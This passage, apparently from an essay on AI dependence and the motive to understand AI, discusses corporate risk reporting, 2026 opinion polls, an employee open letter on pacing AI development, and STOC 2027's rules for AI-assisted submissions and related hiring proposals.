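A sentence in an annual report is a poor measure of effort, because one bank might write it and do nothing more while another tests its models thoroughly without reporting it. Seventy-one of the largest 100 companies reported some measure to reduce AI risk, but they rarely linked it to a particular risk. The researchers also gathered the documents only once, mostly in January and February 2026, so the results can't show whether companies' interest was rising or falling, though they do show that outsiders would have trouble finding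 out.

A reporting rule might give managers who have never measured their company's dependence on AI a reason to do so. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British companies cut their emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors after the government made them publish the figures. A similar rule for AI could require each company to report which decisions it couldn't make without AI and when it last tested the alternative.

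### Public worry and the effort to learn

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Majorities in both main parties thought it was developing too fast. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

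Neither figure measures how much people try to understand AI. Someone can want AI to slow down without wanting to read about it, just as many Americans worried about fuel prices without being able to name a fossil fuel. That may be reasonable, because a voter needs little technical knowledge to support a slower pace. The figures also can't show whether dependence causes the worry. A pollster could find out more by asking people how much they would lose without AI and whether they had checked an AI system's answer in the past week.

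AI companies' own employees have more ability to understand the technology and more reason to think they can influence it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing development requires measuring it, so this was partly a request for better understanding. Alarm about where the technology was heading explains the letter more easily than dependence does, but the signatories also followed Emerson's suggestion that people in a weak position join with others who share it.

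The clearest example of AI weakening the motive to understand comes from theoretical computer science. STOC, a leading conference in the field, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. An author who can publish that way has less reason to do the slow work of mastering a paper's argument, and competitors who do that work may publish fewer papers.

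The committee allows both authors and reviewers to use AI, but it limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video in which one author explains the work. By November its public list showed 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 at earlier conferences, though AI may not account for the whole increase. The video requirement restores some of the motive to understand by making understanding a condition of publication. But it applies only to the results, and an author could explain a proof well without knowing anything about the model that found it.

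An author could also read out an explanation that an AI system had written. Answers to follow-up questions are harder to fake, and a group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed a change in hiring that would allow for such questions. According to *How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026), they want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.
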